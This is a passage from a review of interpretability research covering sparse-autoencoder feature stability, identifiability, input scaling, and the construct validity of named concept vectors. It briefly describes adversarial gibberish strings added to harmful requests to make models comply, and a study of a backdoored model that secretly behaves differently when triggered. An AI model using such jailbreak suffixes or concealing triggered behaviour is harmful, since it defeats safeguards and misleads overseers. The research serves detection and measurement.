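Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, began from the same random seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching features between layers depended on these shared starting weights.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's.

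On average, a feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs. Features tended towards the extremes, as Paulo and Belrose's results had suggested. About 52 percent were *stable*, meaning they recurred in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were *unstable*, recurring in at most 5 percent. The average is much higher than in the earlier study, partly because this test ignores the encoder weights. The two studies also used different models, parts of the network and dictionary sizes.

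The type of autoencoder made a large difference too.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU gave the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the densest TopK version and had a third as many unstable features, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8 percent of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

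To see how much the unstable features matter, the team switched off groups of features and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18 percent, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones), so the team switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Switching off the stable features still did far more damage. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

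But these are averages over ordinary text. A feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour would also have a small average effect, so a safety researcher can't dismiss an unstable feature on these grounds.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same subspace. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. One would expect this from the uniqueness theorem, because having 20 directions in one plane violates its first condition. The result resembles the rotation of ordinary factors, where the data determine a subspace but not the axes within it.

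In GPT-2, the leading directions among one run's unstable features accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as those runs' own leading directions did. But the unstable features effectively occupied 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. A subspace that large isn't very specific, since it contains around 60 percent of a random direction's squared length. The artificial test shows that a shared subspace can make features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

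They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the features were stable, although many received convincing automatic descriptions. Stability therefore depends on something GPT-2 acquires in training, and measuring it reveals a failure that the descriptions alone would hide.

A dictionary built from stable features also explained almost as much of the variance in the activations as an ordinary one. To build it, the team pooled the distinct features from several runs, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the new dictionary briefly.

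Other findings can be stable even when the features aren't. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve equations from physics and trained three autoencoders on each. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, but a measure of how localised their causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained networks.

### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues propose a stricter standard that covers feature strengths as well as directions. They call a type of autoencoder *nearly identifiable* if, with unlimited data, any two training runs would give almost the same decoder directions and almost the same strengths for every input, apart from the order and signs of the features.

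The strengths need their own condition because they can differ even when the dictionaries are identical. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and two features can be active at a time. The activation (1.4, 1.4) could consist of 1.4 units of each of the first two features or one unit of each of the last two. Both descriptions are exact and equally sparse, so two encoders could activate different features for the same input. A penalty on the sum of the strengths would favour the second description, because its total is 2 instead of 2.8, but TopK would not distinguish between them. That may be one reason ReLU autoencoders are more repeatable.

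To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues require that features which occur in the data don't overlap too much. Take all the features that are active in either of two inputs, and let D contain their decoder directions. For any strengths z of these features, the condition is

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

If δ is 0, the directions are at right angles. In the example, the directions weighted by the strengths (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1) add up to the zero vector, so δ can't be below 1. Classical theory requires the condition to hold for every possible set of features, which nobody can check in a large dictionary, but we can measure it for the sets that actually occur.

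The paper proves that if two autoencoders satisfy the condition and the data are varied enough, the differences between their directions and strengths shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. When the team formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, they found their original assumption about variety too weak and replaced it. The new assumption requires the strengths of features that occur together to vary freely, so that k active features represent at least k real differences among the inputs.

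The team made three changes to TopK autoencoders in sequence. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty on overlapping directions, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that takes five steps. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M with 4,096 features. The third column is the average cosine between matched directions. The last column is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one, after matching.

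| Version | Reconstruction error | Agreement of directions | Agreement on active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also with the overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with five encoder steps | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data with random directions, the final version was almost perfect. Its runs agreed on 99.7 percent of active features, compared with 11 percent for TopK. But the strengths in this data were negative as often as positive, which put TopK at a disadvantage.

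On Pythia, most of the improvement came from allowing negative strengths. The overlap penalty reduced agreement on active features there, but raised it from 0.52 to 0.59 in DINOv2, an image model. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction in both models but the least agreement on directions and active features. On Pythia, though, it made strengths more similar across runs than TopK did. Nelson and colleagues blame the remaining instability mainly on training that doesn't reach the best solution. The theory explains what a repeatable autoencoder would need, but no version yet combines the best reconstruction with the most repeatable features on real activations.

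### How the scale of the data changes the features

Two runs can agree with each other and still depend on a choice the researcher made before training. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied one such choice, the scale of the input. A language model's *readout*, the matrix that turns its final activation vector into scores for the possible next words, amplifies some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second. An autoencoder trained on the scores will therefore mostly reconstruct the first direction, even though the second can still be recovered from them.

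Xiao and Wilson generated artificial features, applied the readout, and measured the average cosine between the learned directions and the true ones. The cosine was 0.913 when the readout amplified all directions equally, but 0.506 when the strongest amplification was 100 times the weakest. Removing the unequal amplification before training brought the cosine back to 0.913, even though this added no information.

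Generating the features in the space of the scores instead reversed the advantage. The average cosine was then 0.836 with the amplification left in and 0.482 with it removed. The best scale is therefore the one in which the features are sparse combinations of simple directions, and nobody knows which scale that is in a real network.

Factor analysts meet a similar problem when they choose between covariances and correlations. Suppose two tests with variance 1 correlate 0.5. Their first principal component gives them equal weights of 0.71. If the analyst reports the first test in units a tenth as large, its scores become ten times as big, and the weights computed from covariances become 1.00 and 0.05. Using correlations instead puts both tests on the same scale and makes the weights equal again.

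In the common factor model, multiplying a test's scores by 10 multiplies its loadings by 10 and its unique variance by 100, and the same factors fit as well as before. A sparse autoencoder has no unique variances to absorb such a change, so it behaves more like principal component analysis, in which rescaling a variable can change the components.

Standardising every activation coordinate to variance 1 would correspond to using correlations. This equalises the coordinates' variances but doesn't remove the readout's amplification, which is a property of the network's weights.

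Xiao and Wilson compared autoencoders trained with and without the readout's amplification, using 18 combinations of model, text and sparsity across three small language models. Removing the amplification improved reconstruction of the unamplified activations in all 18 combinations but worsened reconstruction of the scores in 17. Each method did better on roughly the errors it was trained to reduce, so researchers can't use this comparison to determine which features are right. In a separate test with a small set of labels, longer training cut the advantage of removing the amplification from 0.020 to 0.002 of the variance in the scores.

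### Convention or partly recovered structure

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and not a list of the features a model truly uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, similarly advise treating the features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. The features depend on the starting weights, the size of the dictionary, the type of autoencoder and the scale of the data. This supports the reading, because the researcher chooses all of these rather than the network determining them.

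Gerasimov and colleagues found that half of the features recur in nearly every run, carry most of the useful signal and largely disappear when the network is untrained. These results would be surprising if features were only a convention. They fit better with the view that a dictionary partly recovers a real structure, and they are good evidence that trained activations have some preferred sparse directions.

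The evidence for real structure is much stronger for stable features than for the dictionary as a whole. A researcher may be able to defend a claim about the subspace an unstable feature shares with others, but has little reason to treat the feature's exact direction as special. The evidence for the stable features is still incomplete, because all 96 runs used one type of autoencoder, one dictionary size and one scale. It would be stronger if the same features recurred when researchers varied those choices.

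Even if a feature recurs across runs, the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting stability across runs and separately testing how the network's behaviour changes when a researcher removes a feature or activates it alone.

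## Does a named direction measure the concept it is named after?

A feature can recur in every training run and still have the wrong name. Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's feature after the texts that activate it most, and a probe or mean difference after the labels they used to compute it. Either way, the name is a hypothesis about what the vector measures. Psychologists face the same problem when they name factors, and have developed ways to test such hypotheses.

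### How a factor gets the wrong name

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give an example of how naming a factor after the tests with the largest loadings can go wrong. A researcher finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities share a strong factor, and interprets it as skill in manipulating words. The name seems right at first because people with low scores also have trouble expressing their ideas and misread complex directions. But a block puzzle that the examiner explains in mime also turns out to have a high loading. The original loadings were correct, but the name wrongly implied that tests without words would have low loadings.

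Cronbach and Meehl call an unobserved attribute such as anxiety a *construct*, and the degree to which a test measures it the test's *construct validity*. No single correlation can establish construct validity. Suppose students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with how much the students sweat when their money is threatened, and with their friends' ratings of how tense they are. The more such predictions come true, the better the evidence that the test measures anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl add that regarding factors as "real dimensions", rather than just a convenient way to describe the data, requires much more evidence.

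The best-known dispute of this kind is about general intelligence. Nearly all mental tests correlate positively with one another, and Spearman thought the general factor behind this might be a kind of mental energy. Critics such as Stephen Jay Gould objected that this treats a pattern of correlations as a thing in the head, a mistake called *reification*.

Godfrey Thomson had shown much earlier how the pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has many small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If two tests draw on shares p and q of the abilities, their correlation is about √(pq). Three tests that draw on 64, 49 and 36 percent of the abilities then have correlations of about 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the same as in the earlier three-test example. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, although there is no general ability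 behind the tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem in language models' benchmark scores. Factor analysis gives one dominant factor that seems to be mostly a proxy for model size, though a researcher could easily call it general capability. The sizes were known, so Kearns could include size in a statistical model as a separate influence on capabilities. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the statistical model fitted better, even allowing for its complexity.

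### Reliability and validity

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines *reliability* as agreement between two measurements of the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. *Convergent validity* is agreement between measurements of the same trait by very different methods. *Discriminant validity* means that a measurement doesn't agree too closely with measurements of other traits.

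In a 1936 study by Robert Thorndike, three parts of a test of social intelligence correlated on average 0.28 with one another, but 0.36 with three parts of a test of mental alertness. The results therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

Measuring two traits by the same method can also make their scores correlate. In another early study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, almost as highly as repeated ratings of the same trait. But the ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske therefore want a measure to correlate more highly with a different measure of the same trait than with a measure of another trait that uses the same method. They admit that most psychological tests probably fail this requirement.

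Each of these checks has a counterpart for concept vectors.

| | Psychological test | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Two halves of the test agree | Vectors from two halves of the same texts agree |
| Convergent validity | Different methods agree on the trait | Vectors from different kinds of text agree |
| Discriminant validity | Tests of other traits give different results | The vector doesn't detect or change other concepts equally well |

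### A thousand vectors from stories

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed mean differences for 1,036 concepts, each paired with an opposite, such as warmth and coldness. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. The stories came in matched pairs with the same characters and situation, so that ideally only the concept differed. The team averaged over each story the activations of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

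The table shows how the vectors improved with more stories. The last column compares vectors for the same concept from separate sets of stories.

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985 to 0.997 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994 to 0.995 |

The vectors are highly reliable when computed from all the stories. But eight stories per side were already enough for fairly good detection, even though a different eight would have given a very different vector. Accurate detection is therefore poor evidence that a vector's direction is reliable.

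Convergent validity was lower. Scherbakov and colleagues computed one vector from each of the two story-writing models, and the cosine between them was typically only 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees instead of 6. Each of these vectors also used 500 stories per side, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Part of each vector must come from how that model writes about the concept.

A vector from one writer's stories classified the other's almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. But the test was easy, since a classifier that used only the words in the stories typically reached 0.986 on the English ones. To check whether the vectors depended on a few words, the team replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts with neutral nouns such as "place". Eight of the new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, but the vector for a utilitarian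 choice in a moral dilemma had a cosine of only 0.78. The vectors mostly don't depend on those 60 words, though they may still depend on the rest of the vocabulary.

### Can we tell warmth from empathy?

Some of the vectors are very close to one another. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with the one for care versus harm. The warmth vector's median cosine with the other concepts is 0.163.

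Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether such neighbours could be two estimates of the same vector. They split each concept's stories in half and computed a vector from each half. Using the sine of the angle between vectors as the distance, they compared a concept's distance from its nearest neighbour with the distance that sampling error alone would produce. They compared neighbours across different halves so that shared sampling error couldn't make them look more alike. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the neighbour was more than 2.4 times the distance expected from sampling error, so warmth and empathy have different vectors.

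However, this is a weak test of discriminant validity because sampling error shrinks as the number of stories grows. With enough stories, even near-synonyms would pass if the writers treated them slightly differently. Campbell and Fiske would compare the similarity between neighbours with the similarity between vectors for the same concept obtained by different methods. The typical cosine between two writers' vectors for the same concept is 0.87, lower than the 0.943 between warmth and empathy. The two writers may agree better than usual about warmth, but the difference between warmth and empathy could easily be smaller than the difference between writers.

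Many of the vectors also share a general contrast between good and bad. This resembles what psychologists call the *halo effect*, in which a teacher who likes a pupil may rate everything about that pupil too highly. The strongest direction that the concept vectors have in common seems to run from good to bad. In Llama, the vector for earning versus breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with this direction, which therefore accounts for 81 percent of the vector's squared length.

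"Good versus bad" is also just a name the team chose from the concepts with the highest cosines. They checked it using the mean difference between five-star and one-star product reviews. This vector had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept vector, which closely follows the shared direction. A cosine of 0.3 is far higher than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions, but it leaves most of the direction unexplained.

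### Detection and steering with the story vectors

The team tested whether the vectors detect their concepts in ordinary text by searching 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages. For each side of each concept, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from each collection and marked the words where the vector responded most strongly. Another language model judged whether the marked words expressed the concept. It confirmed at least one example of every concept for each of the three model families, and at least 64 examples for about 90% of concepts. It accepted about half of the candidate texts.

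This is good evidence that the vectors respond to something close to the concepts they are named after in real text. But these texts were the top 0.1 percent of each collection, so the test doesn't show how many examples the vectors missed. The judge also considered only the intended concept and its opposite, so if the warmth vector picked out a passage for its empathy, the judge could still have counted it as warm.

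The steering test has the same gap, because the judge again rated only the intended concept. The team added each vector while the models answered neutral prompts, then rated the answers from 0 to 2 with AxBench's combined score. At the best layer and strength, the averages were 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. In one example, a user asked for help understanding a new office policy. Without steering, Llama offered to help. When the team steered it towards terseness, it answered, "I can't help with that," which is terse but also a refusal.

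Some of the names may be too narrow. Scherbakov and colleagues took a standard set of harmful requests and added strings of near-gibberish that an algorithm chose to make the models comply. In Qwen and Gemma, one of the vectors that changed most was named for refusing to help with biological weapons, although the requests covered many kinds of harm. This vector probably largely measures refusal in general.

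They then pushed Qwen back towards refusal along the five vectors that had changed most at a late layer. The average harmfulness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Random vectors of the same size lowered it only to 0.377. The chosen vectors clearly affect whether Qwen complies, but the result doesn't show that each one affects compliance with the particular kind of request it is named after.

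### Control tasks for probes

A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the concept it is named after. For example, a flexible enough probe can memorise the labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*, in which the researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a linear probe distinguishes nouns from verbs with 95 percent accuracy and predicts random labels with 60 percent accuracy, its selectivity is 35 points. A larger probe with accuracies of 96 and 90 percent has a selectivity of only 6 points, so its success may be mostly due to memorising.

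Selectivity doesn't test discriminant validity, though, because random labels lack the correlations that real concepts have with one another. A truth probe that picks up statement length, as in the earlier example, could still have high selectivity.

Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks, along with the simplest probe that works and repeated runs on different splits of the data. But they don't accept a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses the concept, and they recommend testing that with interventions. *Amnesic probing* removes the probe's direction from the activations and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. If the behaviour doesn't change, the network may still use the concept, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. *Activation patching* copies the component along the probe's direction from one input to another and checks whether the output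 changes accordingly.

Nearly perfect detection can be only weak evidence that a vector measures the concept it is named after. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that secretly behaved differently when its prompt contained a trigger. They took short dialogues in which the assistant was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and computed the difference in mean activations between those where it answered yes and those where it answered no. This vector detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. But MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have detected it. If so, the high AUROC is only weak evidence that the vector measures the model's awareness of danger.

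### When a label fits only part of the range

Researchers usually check the name of a sparse autoencoder's feature by steering with it at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, also varied the strength, steered with several features at once and compared the results with those from random directions.

One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The team added the feature's decoder direction at different strengths while the model answered questions about itself, with 96 answers at each strength.

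| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the direction removed the disclaimers, which shouldn't have happened if the label described what the direction does. At +500, the model instead began to talk about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature within its usual range of activation, not the effect of moving along the direction.

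However, most of the text at +500 was poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers avoided repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. The disclaimers may therefore have disappeared partly because the model's writing broke down. Another feature's typical vocabulary also disappeared at high strength, but 89 percent of those answers were loops or nonsense.

The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, which had a feature with a similar label. Subtracting 200 units of it lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6 to 100 percent, while 89 percent of the answers were still well formed. This shows that the label was incomplete, but it contradicts the label less than the Qwen result does, because subtracting a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers and the model has to write something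 in their place.

Nobody yet knows how common such cases are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen using a rule they had set in advance. The rule flagged only one, which they rejected after reading the answers. But Qwen's writing often deteriorated at the strengths that changed its style, so the screen could easily have missed cases.

### Testing a name by intervention

These experiments are possible because a researcher can record a network's activations exactly, run the same input again and change only one vector. A psychologist can't add one unit of anxiety to a person and leave everything else the same.

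Cronbach and Meehl already considered it more informative to retest people after an experimental intervention than after ordinary experience. They cite Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and who argued that the maze was the better measure of planning. But an operation affects more than planning, and nobody can repeat it on the same patient with a different amount of tissue. In a network, researchers can easily steer with a vector at many strengths and compare its effects with those of random vectors of the same size. They could also steer with a warmth vector and rate the answers for empathy, care and politeness as well as warmth, which would test discriminant validity directly.

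Even a successful intervention can have effects that you wouldn't predict from the direction's name. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features at once, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. In some answers, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This kind of damage appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. The usual automatic checks for repeated words can miss side effects. They found no problem in some sets of answers whose vocabulary was about a third as varied as normal.

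Strong steering can also produce activations that no ordinary text would. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted 1,000 units of one feature in Qwen, the activations became about 1.6 times as long and turned by about 50 degrees. The network may respond to such activations differently from how it handles the concept in normal use. Weaker steering reduces this risk, but its effects are harder to detect.

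Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can also work through a pathway unrelated to the supposed mechanism. This happens in a made-up network with two coordinates, where the output depends only on the second. In ordinary texts, the first coordinate equals the concept and the second is always zero. The vector (1, 1) then detects the concept perfectly, because the second coordinate adds nothing to the score. Adding the same vector to the activations changes the output, because it raises the second coordinate. The vector passes both tests, yet the concept has no influence on the output for ordinary texts. Activation patching along (1, 1) would give the same false impression, since it changes the second coordinate too. A researcher could discover the mistake by comparing the altered activations with those from real texts, where the second coordinate is always zero.
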